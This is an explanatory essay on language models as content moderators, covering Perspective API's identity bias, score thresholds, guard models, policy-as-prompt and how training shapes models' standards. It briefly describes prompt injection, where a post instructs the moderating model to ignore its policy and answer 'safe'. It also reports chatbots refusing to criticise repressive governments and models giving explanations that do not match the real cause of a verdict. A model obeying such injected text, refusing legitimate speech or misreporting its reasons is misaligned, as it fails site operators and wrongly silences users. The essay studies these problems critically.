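# Language models as judges of acceptable speech: norms, bias, vagueness and appeal

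## What does it mean for a language model to decide which speech is acceptable?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, accounts or works to leave up, limit or remove under a set of rules. Websites have long relied on hired reviewers, user complaints and simple software that catches the most obvious cases. A growing share of the work now goes to language models. Developers train these programs on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the programs can answer questions about a text they are given. Social media companies use them to judge users' posts, and schools and government agencies have begun to ask them similar questions.

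Deciding whether a comment is hateful or a book is suitable for children presupposes a content norm, meaning a shared or imposed standard for which speech is acceptable in a given setting. These norms vary widely. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) observe that removing child pornography or terrorist propaganda has broad support, but people disagree so much about other content that venues filter by different standards. *Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes moderating by comparison with past cases, adds that the right verdict on the same post can change with the platform, the culture, the group of users and the latest policy update.

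### One comment, judged three ways

A reader might comment under a news article, "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment." The sentence comes from AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, a review of a widely used moderation program.

To judge a comment that expresses agreement, a human reviewer with a rulebook would first read the previous comment. If that comment urged readers to burn down a neighbour's house, a rule against endorsing violence might also apply to the agreement. If it complained about bus fares, the reviewer would leave the agreement up. In both cases, the reviewer can point to the rule afterwards. A colleague may read that rule differently, or may not yet have learned last month's revision, and OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) gives this inconsistency as one reason to automate the work.

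AlgorithmWatch reviewed Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that other programs can call over the internet. It is a toxicity classifier trained on comments that people have labelled, and it gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. The comment above scored 32%, but only 3% when AlgorithmWatch replaced "Black woman" with "French man". Fortune (2017) reported a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman". A person familiar with Jigsaw explained that training comments with phrases of that kind were likely to contain swear words or other offensive language too, and the classifier had picked up the correlation.

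A score alone doesn't decide whether a comment is published, because somebody at the website has to choose a threshold. A site that holds back everything above 0.3 would hold back this comment, and a site that uses 0.7, as some researchers did, would publish it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score is a poor guide to choosing a threshold, because it doesn't correspond to how severe a comment is or to how many labellers would agree about it. Jigsaw also normalised the score against a collection that was half toxic and half not, which is unlike any real comment section. Perspective scored each text in isolation, so the score didn't take into account the previous comment, on which the human reviewer's whole judgement depended.

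If the site holds the comment back and the complaint was about bus fares, that is a false positive, an acceptable text that the system flags as unacceptable. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the system flags. Both terms apply only once somebody has decided which texts are acceptable, so an error count is always relative to a norm.

With a language model, the operator asks a question in words. In the general form given in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the operator joins an instruction $I$, a policy $P$ and the content $C$ into one prompt $q$. The model then yields a probability for each label $y_i$ that the policy defines, $P_\theta(y = y_i \mid q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numerical settings the model learned in training. With only two labels, violation and non-violation, the output looks much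 like a classifier's score, but the input is quite different. The paper's sample prompt has room for the author's username, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts, and an operator could add the previous comment. The model can also write out reasons for its label.

Operators decide how much policy to put in the prompt, though, and may include very little. Supplying the site's written rules with each request is called policy-as-prompt by researchers. An operator who asks only whether the comment is "hateful" gives a bare instruction, and the model relies on the meaning of the word it learned in training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large, mostly unlabelled collection. Post-training then uses examples, human or AI preferences and written principles to shape how the model answers and what it declines to do.

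The word "decide" can mislead here, because a model only outputs a label. The comment disappears because a company has arranged to remove comments with that label, and the same is true of a score of 0.32. Unlike the reviewer or Perspective, a language model can supply the standard as well as apply it. The reviewer applies a rulebook that somebody wrote, and Perspective relies on labels and thresholds that people chose, however poorly they documented the choice. A language model given only a bare instruction may apply a standard that nobody at the organisation chose.

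### Platforms, public bodies and chatbots

The most familiar case is judging users' posts on a platform. The platform usually has written rules, posts are often public before they are judged, and users can in principle appeal the decision.

A public body may instead use a model to screen works or people, such as books for a school library or applicants for a permit. US officials did something similar when they gave a chatbot descriptions of humanities grants. The people affected may never learn that a model was involved, and they can lose money, a permit or a book's place in the library. In the United States, constitutional limits on the treatment of speech also bind governments in ways that they generally do not bind private companies.

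A chatbot also acts as an arbiter when it declines to write something a user asked for, which developers call a refusal. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) reports on research by the Oversight Board, a body funded by Meta that reviews the company's moderation decisions. The Board found that leading models were twice as likely to refuse to criticise a government if it was repressive. A refusal deletes nothing, and the user can still write the criticism unaided. But a user who wants to complain has no post to restore and, in most cases, no rule to cite.

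Because of these differences, a low error rate on social media posts is a poor guide to how the same model would sort grant proposals, and a model that labels other people's insults accurately may still refuse harmless requests.

### From word lists to general models

Automated moderation is much older than language models. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a history and critique for the digital-rights group EFF, begins with spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Keyword lists are transparent and take few resources to run, but they block victims who quote an insult along with the people who used it, and they miss creative misspellings. Platforms began using machine-learning classifiers in about 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*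 (Bernard, 2025). In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any person saw it.

Jigsaw released Perspective on 23 February 2017. Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and to the conclusion that abuse drives people out of conversations. The definition of toxicity reflects that origin. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Jigsaw's instructions to labellers were looser. Hartmann and colleagues point out that labellers could mark a comment as toxic for its rudeness alone or its expected effect alone, so the classifier learned a broader standard than the published one. A reporter who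 tried the service for MIT Technology Review's *It’s Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet’s Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) called its early results erratic.

Publishers adopted Perspective anyway. Jigsaw (2021) announced that it was processing 500 million requests a day and described how customers used the scores. The New York Times used them to sort comments for its moderators and to approve those most likely to pass, and opened about a third more articles to comments. The gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings and bans based on the scores, with a human moderator handling appeals. Other sites showed commenters the likely verdict before they posted, and in a study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40 percent of users then changed their comment. Jigsaw was reporting on its own product, but its examples show one classifier's standard of toxicity being applied in newspapers, games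 and comment sections at once.

Researchers also relied on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study it, and found that 29 used it to remove "toxic" text from training data for language models and 61 used it to evaluate the finished models. Some of the systems now replacing Perspective therefore reflect its judgements. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without version numbers or a changelog. When other researchers used a later version to rescore the same standard set of test prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

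Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the tool because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw offers customers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

The market has moved to general models with a written prompt. OpenAI published a method for moderating with GPT-4 in August 2023. It later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model with downloadable weights that takes a developer's policy and returns a label with an explanation (Neumann and Turk, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*). TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. Meta had been using language models for second opinions since 2025, and in 2026 it set out to rely on them far more.

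### Why organisations delegate

Automated moderation is usually justified by the volume of content. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. No workforce could read or watch everything at that rate. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* grants that AI looks like the perfect answer to this problem, but argues that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should. That seems right but incomplete. Scale makes some automation unavoidable, but it does not determine which judgements to automate.

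Another, simpler motive is to save money. The Portuguese media company Cofina told Jigsaw that Perspective had cut its human moderation by 60 percent and saved at least two hours a day. Language models save on wages, but they cost more to run than the small classifiers that came before them, and Neumann and Turk list cost as one obstacle to wide deployment. To lower this cost, OpenAI suggests using a large model's labels to train a much smaller one. Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, co-founded a company whose lighter moderation model is, he says, cheaper to run than the leading general ones.

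Perspective reached 18 languages in its decade of operation. Meta (2026) says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was limited to about 80 languages. But a system can cover a language without being accurate in it, and Neumann and Turk list drops in performance outside English among the models' known limits.

Rules also change, and a classifier adapts slowly, since a new rule can mean fresh labels, retraining and redeployment. OpenAI's method shortens the cycle from months to hours, by the company's account:

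1. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples by hand.
2. The model labels the same examples from the guideline, without access to the experts' answers.
3. The experts study the disagreements, ask the model for its reasoning, and rewrite whatever wording proved ambiguous. They repeat the last two steps until the results satisfy them.

Willner compares drafting policy without such tests to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". The procedure is sound, though OpenAI's estimate of the time saved deserves some caution because it sells the model. The procedure also depends on a written policy, so an operator who gives the model a bare instruction gets none of the benefit.

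The argument for automation that its critics find hardest to dismiss is that moderation harms the people who do it. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton about pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rapes and self-harm. York and McSherry, who are critical of automated moderation, call relief for such workers its primary benefit, though they note that the people hired to train the models face a similar burden. The argument is strongest for graphic material, where norms are also least disputed. It gives less support for automating contested judgments, such as whether a comment is disrespectful, even if reading abuse all day is also harmful.

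The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users as possible benefits, and bias, invented facts and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language as risks. Other risks come from how organisations use the models. An operator may leave the standard undefined, so that speakers cannot know in advance what counts as hateful. A model may flag some dialects, such as African American English, more often than others. If many organisations rely on the same few systems, a norm may stay in force after the people it governs have stopped accepting it. Screening before publication can prevent a text from reaching any reader, and a speaker whose post is wrongly removed may find nobody with the time or authority to restore it.

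## How does a model reach a verdict, and where do its standards come from?

Suppose a news site sends a language model the comment "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and asks, "Is this comment hateful? Answer Yes or No." Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. Using settings it learned in training, the model puts these numbers through the same long series of calculations it would use to continue a recipe or a poem. This produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

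### From two scores to a removal

The site needs only the score for "Yes", $y$, and the score for "No", $n$. A standard formula turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{Yes}) = \frac{\exp(y)}{\exp(y) + \exp(n)}$$

With invented scores of $y = 1.2$ and $n = 0.4$, $\exp(1.2)$ is about 3.32 and $\exp(0.4)$ about 1.49, so $p(\text{Yes})$ is 3.32 divided by 4.81, or about 0.69. Given this same output, a site that removes comments at 0.5 or above would remove this one, while a site with a threshold of 0.7 would keep it.

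The formula compares "Yes" with "No" and ignores every other token, so 0.69 does not mean a 69% chance that the comment is hateful. A model might give "Yes" a probability of 2% and "No" 0.9%, with nearly all the rest on openings such as "It depends", and the result would still be 0.69.

Real systems add some adjustments. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, describe a family of Google moderation models that use this version:

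$$\frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives each word. Google used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ in its published tests. These values give the same result as the simple formula, and raising either one pulls the result towards 0.5. At $T = 2$, for example, the comment's 0.69 falls to 0.60, so an engineer could move the comment below a threshold of 0.65 without changing the model or the site's rules.

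If the site uses an ordinary chatbot's one-word answer, the threshold is hidden. Software that always picks the likelier of the two words in effect sets it at 0.5. Developers usually add some randomness to the choice of words, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains. If the software drew "Yes" or "No" in proportion to their probabilities, the same comment would get a "No" about three times in ten.

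Choosing a threshold means judging which mistakes are worse. If the score $p$ were the true probability that a comment is hateful, the site should remove the comment when $p$ times the harm of leaving hateful speech up is greater than $(1 - p)$ times the harm of a wrongful removal. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two harms as equal, while a threshold of 0.7 treats a wrongful removal as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, as bad. Whoever is responsible for the site's rules should decide how to weigh these harms, but in practice the threshold often comes from somewhere else. Google's researchers advise customers to adjust ShieldGemma's threshold themselves, because the model may interpret violations too strictly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of eight models, used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma and took a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective from an earlier study. It also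 notes that OpenAI publishes the categories of its moderation service, but users cannot see where the service draws the line between a violation and an acceptable text.

### How much of the meaning the model must supply

The site's question about hatefulness is a bare instruction, so the whole definition has to come from training.

Under policy-as-prompt, the site would put its rule on hateful comments in front of the question. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, contrast this with the older method of training a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025) and has to infer the rule from what the examples have in common. A written prompt gives the model the rule directly. But while one annotator's misreading hardly matters among thousands of labels, a prompt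 states the rule only once, so its wording matters more. Palla and colleagues warn that replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing the punctuation, can noticeably alter the output.

A written rule against comments that "dehumanise" a group narrows the question a good deal, but the model still supplies the meaning of "dehumanise". The rule may also not be the model's only instruction. Neumann and Turk describe a stack of prompts in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the company using the model, so the site's rule is meant to apply only where it doesn't conflict with the developer's. Whether models follow the written rule when there is no conflict is a separate empirical question.

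A guard model is trained specifically to label text as allowed or disallowed under a list of harm categories. For the original *Llama Guard* (2023), Meta's researchers wrote a list of risks and a policy, and collected training examples to match. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's general model Llama 3.1 with further training for this task. Its documentation, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, lists 14 categories, 13 of them from a shared industry standard. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated, and an operator who wants a score can use the probability of the first token. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, keeps this format, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*.

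Meta's developer guide *Llama Guard 3* includes a sample prompt in which the category for hate is the single word "Hate". The model's extra training has attached a particular meaning to that word. Operators can add a description, but the one Meta offers differs slightly from the definition in the model's documentation. The definition covers responses that demean or dehumanise people for characteristics such as race or religion, while the optional description also covers content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. A mild joke about a nationality could therefore violate the description but not the definition, though both have the same category name.

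ShieldGemma combines a guard model with policy-as-prompt, because its prompt always includes a short policy. Google generated most of the data with other language models, added some existing conversations, and reduced the total to 15,000 examples, 10,500 of them for training. Three people rated each example, and the majority decided the label. The full policy on hate speech protects people on the basis of age, veteran status and gender identity, among other things, and allows positive references to a protected group. The one-sentence policy in the training prompt leaves all of this out. An operator who reads only the prompt would not know that the labels may reflect the full policy.

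These designs therefore differ in who writes the standard down and where. A site that uses policy-as-prompt can show a user the rule it gave the model, but not fully how the model interpreted it. With a guard model, the user could read the developer's categories. A site that gave the model only a bare instruction can show only the question it asked.

### What pretraining can teach about acceptability

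A model learns to associate words with the contexts people use them in by repeatedly predicting the next word. Some of those contexts contain judgements. For example, people often use words like "criminal" or "ashamed" when they write about a theft, but seldom when they write about greeting a friend. To predict such text well, a model has to reflect this difference, although nobody has labelled theft as wrong for it.

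News reports and library debates link certain books that parents have tried to remove from schools with sex, race or LGBTQ+ themes, and a model can learn the link without learning much about the books themselves. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six leading models about 200 books that people had formally challenged in the United States and 200 with no such record. The models almost never refused to discuss a book, but their answers about challenged books contained warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often. Depending on the model, 78 to 97% of answers about challenged books mentioned sexual content, although only about 65% of those books contain any. For the other books, 38 to 51% of answers mentioned it, although only about 5% of the books contain any. These gaps could overstate the models' error,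 because the researchers counted keywords and an answer that a book has no sexual scenes may count as a mention. Yu and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies the association and later training determines how cautiously the model expresses it. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so their results cannot confirm it.

The written record is also a poor sample of what people believe. It over-represents people who write a lot, the languages and places that text collections cover best, and subjects that people argue about. People rarely write that ordinary acts, such as eating lunch, are morally acceptable. Communities that express their norms mostly in speech or in private groups leave little for a model to learn from. Text also becomes outdated. Neumann and Turk object that models judge by a distorted reflection of past language, while moderation requires knowing how a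 particular community uses language now.

Two studies from 2021 showed how much evaluative knowledge even early models contained. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, gave models a text followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", essentially as in the formula above. The texts were sentences generated by GPT-2, and the right answers came from Perspective. Across six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity, the largest GPT-2 model was correct 72.7% of the time and the largest T5 model 87.3%. The smallest model did no better than chance.

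These models had no post-training, so the result is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn a usable idea of toxicity from prediction alone. In one variation, Schick and colleagues removed the definition and asked only about "toxic language", which is close to a bare instruction. Small models then performed at chance, while larger ones still did reasonably well. But the scores measure agreement with Perspective, whose flaws the researchers acknowledge. They also drew their examples from the texts that Perspective rated most and least likely to have each attribute, which leaves out many of the borderline cases that moderators find difficult. Nearly all the models did much worse when the researchers deleted the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt, which have nothing to do with toxicity.

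Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, examined a model's internal representations rather than its answers. BERT, an early language model from Google, represents a sentence as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers took questions such as "Should I lie?" and "Should I help?" and found the line along which their points varied most. Disapproved actions lay towards one end and approved actions towards the other, so the researchers called the line a "moral direction". They could then score any new phrase by its position along the line, from −1 to 1. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4, so the score did not depend only on the verb.

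The scores correlated strongly with people's yes-or-no answers to the same questions, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online. But eating meat scored −0.6, close to stealing, although the students were evenly divided about it and most of the online group approved. This may be because, as in my lunch example, people who object to meat write about its morality, while people who eat it without a second thought do not. The researchers had also chosen the verbs that defined the line, and when they used random verbs instead, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best. BERT had learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, and Schramowski and colleagues warn against using such a model for moral advice.

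### Which stage of training sets the standard?

Companies change a model a great deal after pretraining, and several groups of people influence the result. These studies therefore don't show that a model given a bare instruction simply returns the internet's opinion.

Developers train a model on example answers written by annotators and on the annotators' choices between two of the model's answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the annotators in an influential early project were not representative and that its data were almost entirely in English. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, warns that annotators from similar backgrounds can build their shared biases into a model. Developers also train models on written principles, some of which draw on documents such as the Universal Declaration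 of Human Rights. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its own safety policies.

Caputo compares the way a model reaches a verdict to the work of a judge. Pretraining data resemble precedent, a mass of past cases from which a model extracts patterns, and developers add principles to guide it where the patterns allow several answers. The comparison explains why both the data and the principles matter, but a model's label doesn't come with a list of the precedents behind it, which a judge would have to name.

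Researchers can separate the layers by starting from one pretrained model and varying the training that follows. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. The first stage of post-training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, that probability barely changed, while the probability of a supporting answer rose by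 0.15.

Both versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain that difference. The researchers suggest that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote WildChat's answers and often responded cautiously. If so, a company that trains on such conversations may unintentionally adopt another company's view of which issues a model should stay neutral on.

A later stage, preference optimization, trains a model towards answers that raters preferred and away from those they rejected. Bhatia and colleagues report that it usually changed the models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express similar values. There were notable exceptions, including one method that raised support on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers differed in values, preference optimization could reshape the model's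 positions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions itself. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and built training sets in which the first group's answers made up anything from 0 to 100%. After training, they counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and calculated an agreement score:

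$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A model that reproduced a mixture with 70% Democratic answers would score 0.7. When the models answered directly, they tended to favour the majority side more heavily than the mixture did. Supervised fine-tuning alone could move one Llama model's score on the party questions anywhere between 0.00 and 0.99. On questions that the training had not covered, the models moved in the same direction, but less, and the effect levelled off when the mixture became very one-sided.

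The order and method of training also affected a model's preferences. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set removed an earlier preference. With a common form of preference optimization, a balanced set had little effect, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Smaller models trained on a partisan model's outputs acquired its preferences even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who wants to correct a norm therefore has to know how the model acquired it, including whether it came from another model.

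There is also good evidence that training on human preferences does not overwrite everything a model learned before. Developers often train a reward model to score answers by how much people would like them, then use it to steer the main model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same source and amount of preference data, and similar differences were already present in the pretrained models.

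The experiments suggest that post-training can decide a model's position on the questions it covers, and that pretraining has more influence elsewhere. For moderation, this would mean a verdict on an ordinary racial insult depends a lot on annotators and company policy, because developers train heavily on such cases. They probably train less on whether a novel is "inappropriate" for a particular town's school library, so associations from pretraining may matter more there. Applying the findings to moderation is an inference, because both experiments on post-training measured opinions on political and social questions, and nobody has yet repeated them with removal decisions.

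Outsiders also usually have no means of checking this inference. The researchers could assign an effect to a training stage because they ran the stages themselves and kept copies of the model in between. Someone whose comment a commercial model has flagged sees only the finished model. Comparing different companies' models doesn't show which stage is responsible either. In the study of challenged books, the gap in warnings between challenged and other books was 8.4 percentage points for Claude and 15.3 for Gemini, but the two models differ in both pretraining and post-training. Google's researchers attribute some of ShieldGemma's inconsistencies between identity groups to bias in the pretraining data, but without an experiment that isolates its effect. According to Wisniak, even the companies that develop or use a model may be unable to explain a particular decision.

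### Why the stated reason may not be the cause

If a user asks the model why it flagged the comment, it will produce a fluent answer through the same process of prediction that produced the verdict. The answer may describe what influenced the score, or it may be the kind of justification that usually accompanies such a verdict.

A model's reasoning can affect its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. ShieldGemma is prompted to start with "Yes" or "No" and then reason step by step. Because a model produces its tokens in sequence, this reasoning comes too late to affect the verdict, and an operator who uses only the score never sees it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead writes out its reasoning about the policy before it gives a label, and OpenAI says that developers can review this text to understand how the model reaches its decisions. Here the reasoning can affect the label, since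 the label's probability depends on all the text before it. Liu and colleagues found that their models exaggerated the majority opinion much less when they reasoned before answering. But the label's probability also depends on the comment in the prompt, so the words "Black woman" can influence the label directly even if they never appear in the reasoning.

Chance and Chang found signs of such a gap. They asked models whether slurs in 300 social media posts were reclaimed, meaning used among members of the targeted group to express pride or solidarity. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A moderator who read only the explanations might have concluded that the definitions had fixed the problem.

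A better test is to change one feature of the text and keep the rest, as AlgorithmWatch did with the identity words in this comment. If the stated reason was that the comment might endorse abuse, but changing those words makes the score drop sharply, that reason was at best incomplete. The site can run this test in seconds, but the commenter usually can't, and may spend an appeal rebutting a reason that had little to do with the removal.

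## Does a model apply the rule it is given?

A site that doesn't trust the meaning of "hateful" a model learned in training can write its own policy into the prompt. If the policy defines hateful speech as an attack on people for their race or religion, and the model follows it, the learned meaning shouldn't matter. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" would stay up because it attacks nobody, even if comments with such words often contained abuse in the training data.

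Good accuracy under one policy doesn't prove that a model is following it, because a model that ignored the policy would also score well if the policy matched the verdicts it would give anyway. AlgorithmWatch tested Perspective by changing the identity words in a comment and keeping the rest. A test of rule-following instead keeps the text the same, changes the rule, and checks whether the verdict changes when it should.

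### Three rules for the same text

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) ran this test with three short rules. The wording rule prohibits text in which sensitive expressions are explicit, severe or dominant, but tolerates mild or incidental ones. The intent rule prohibits text whose author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. The instructions rule prohibits only practical guidance, or details specific enough to imitate. Someone who asks a chatbot how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule, because the question contains no such guidance or details.

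Four models applied each rule in a separate request: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The texts came from four existing datasets. Civil Comments supplied 20,000 online comments, and Toxic-Chat supplied 5,000 texts from conversations with a chatbot. X-Sensitive covers subjects such as drugs and self-harm, and OpenAI's moderation dataset covers a broad range of harms. The datasets' original labels merge all kinds of harm into one "unsafe" class. GPT-5.2 and Gemini each caught at least 92% of the texts labelled unsafe in every dataset.

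The more revealing measure uses only the texts on which two rules call for different verdicts. If $D_{\neq}$ is the set of such texts, different-label pair accuracy is

$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\text{number of texts in } D_{\neq} \text{ with both verdicts right}}{\text{number of texts in } D_{\neq}}$$

A model that gave the same verdict whatever the rule would score 0, and one that tossed a fair coin for each verdict would average 0.25. These are the scores for the intent rule paired with the instructions rule:

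| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI dataset | Toxic-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Seven of the sixteen scores are no better than chance. Llama, for example, flagged the question about killing under both rules. It also flagged a question about which piracy websites to avoid as if it contained instructions for piracy.

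The models followed the rules to some extent. When the wording rule and the intent rule called for different verdicts on a Civil Comments text, GPT-5.2 gave the correct verdict under both rules 74% of the time. It seems to be much better at telling offensive words from a harmful purpose than at telling a harmful purpose from usable instructions.

Under the wording rule, all four models mostly erred by flagging acceptable texts, often because of mild, joking or quoted language. Under the intent rule, they often missed hostility. In Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the texts with hostile intent and Gemini 25%. Both still had an overall accuracy above 90%, which is easy to reach when few texts are hostile. But in Toxic-Chat, every model except Gemini tended to flag too much under the intent and instructions rules.

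*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) also supports the finding about wording. It tested hate-speech detectors, including GPT-5.1, on tweets in several languages. No threshold gave both few false alarms and few misses. The false alarms came mainly from profane or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group.

### How far to trust the reference labels

No dataset had separate labels for the three rules, so Zhang and colleagues derived them with another model. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, without seeing the rules, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. A text broke the intent rule if its harmful theme and the author's support both scored above 3, and support exceeded the author's critical distance by more than 2. For instance, a text with a theme score of 6 and a support score of 5 would be unsafe if its distance score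 was 2 but safe if it was 4. The main results held when the researchers changed these thresholds.

Five people with research backgrounds in language processing then labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority verdict matched the derived label for 82% of texts under the wording rule, 84% under the intent rule and 98% under the instructions rule. These figures leave out texts without a clear majority, which inflates them somewhat. Any two annotators agreed only 70%, 71% and 83% of the time, respectively.

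Bad labels probably don't explain the models' poor scores. If label errors under the two rules were independent, a model that always sided with the human majority would get both verdicts right in about 0.84 × 0.98, or 82%, of the cases in the table. No model comes close to this rough estimate. The Toxic-Chat results are more doubtful. Even where the intent and instructions rules called for the same verdict, Gemini matched both labels only 24% of the time, which suggests that the labels may fit these conversations badly. The other three datasets are enough to support the main finding.

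### Deleting a rule, moving it or rewording it

Platforms usually supply a list of rules, and deleting one shows whether it affects a model's verdict. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that violated a list and deleted only the rules they violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply whatever policy an operator supplies, switched in only 36%.

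When Li and colleagues removed the whole list, the models called almost everything safe. So having a policy affected the verdict a great deal, but having the relevant rule in it often didn't. Perhaps the models treat any list of prohibitions as a cue to look for unsafe content, and then rely on their general idea of what is unsafe.

DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers rearranged the rules, though their order shouldn't matter either. All these models are small, and Li and colleagues were arguing for their own guard model. But *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly found that, with images, existing models often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow a changed policy.

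The phrasing of a policy can also change a model's verdicts. Palla and colleagues, who coined the term policy-as-prompt, tested this with 2,115 requests for playlists that moderators at a large music platform had labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policy. The model was most accurate with the version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordier version. Adding information such as facts and examples improved average accuracy, though not equally for every category.

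A version with altered punctuation was right 78.90% of the time and a more concise one 78.97%, yet they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when systems with equal overall accuracy disagree about individual cases. A platform that compared only the averages would have no reason to prefer either version, but its choice could decide whether a particular user's request went through.

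### Why a prompt cannot guarantee compliance

Neumann, Turk and colleagues argue that such failures won't simply disappear as models improve. A policy is more input text that makes some outputs more likely than others, so writing "must" in it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. The developer's instructions also take priority over the site's. The prompt contains the post under review too, so the post's author can include an instruction to ignore the policy and answer "safe", which security researchers call prompt injection. A human moderator who read such an instruction would probably remove the post.

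They also object that policy-as-prompt relies on a single text for all of the judgement. In a traditional system, specialists draft a guideline, moderators test it on hard cases, and their disagreements lead to a better draft. Volunteer moderators who stop applying their community's rules may lose the knowledge they need to revise them. Communities may even rewrite their rules so that the model misreads them less often.

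Palla and colleagues also fear that platforms will come to prefer simple rules that models process well, and that moderation will become more uniform, much as the American Television Code of the 1950s pushed local stations towards the same content. They note that when a verdict is wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether the cause was the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it or the combination of the two. They recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

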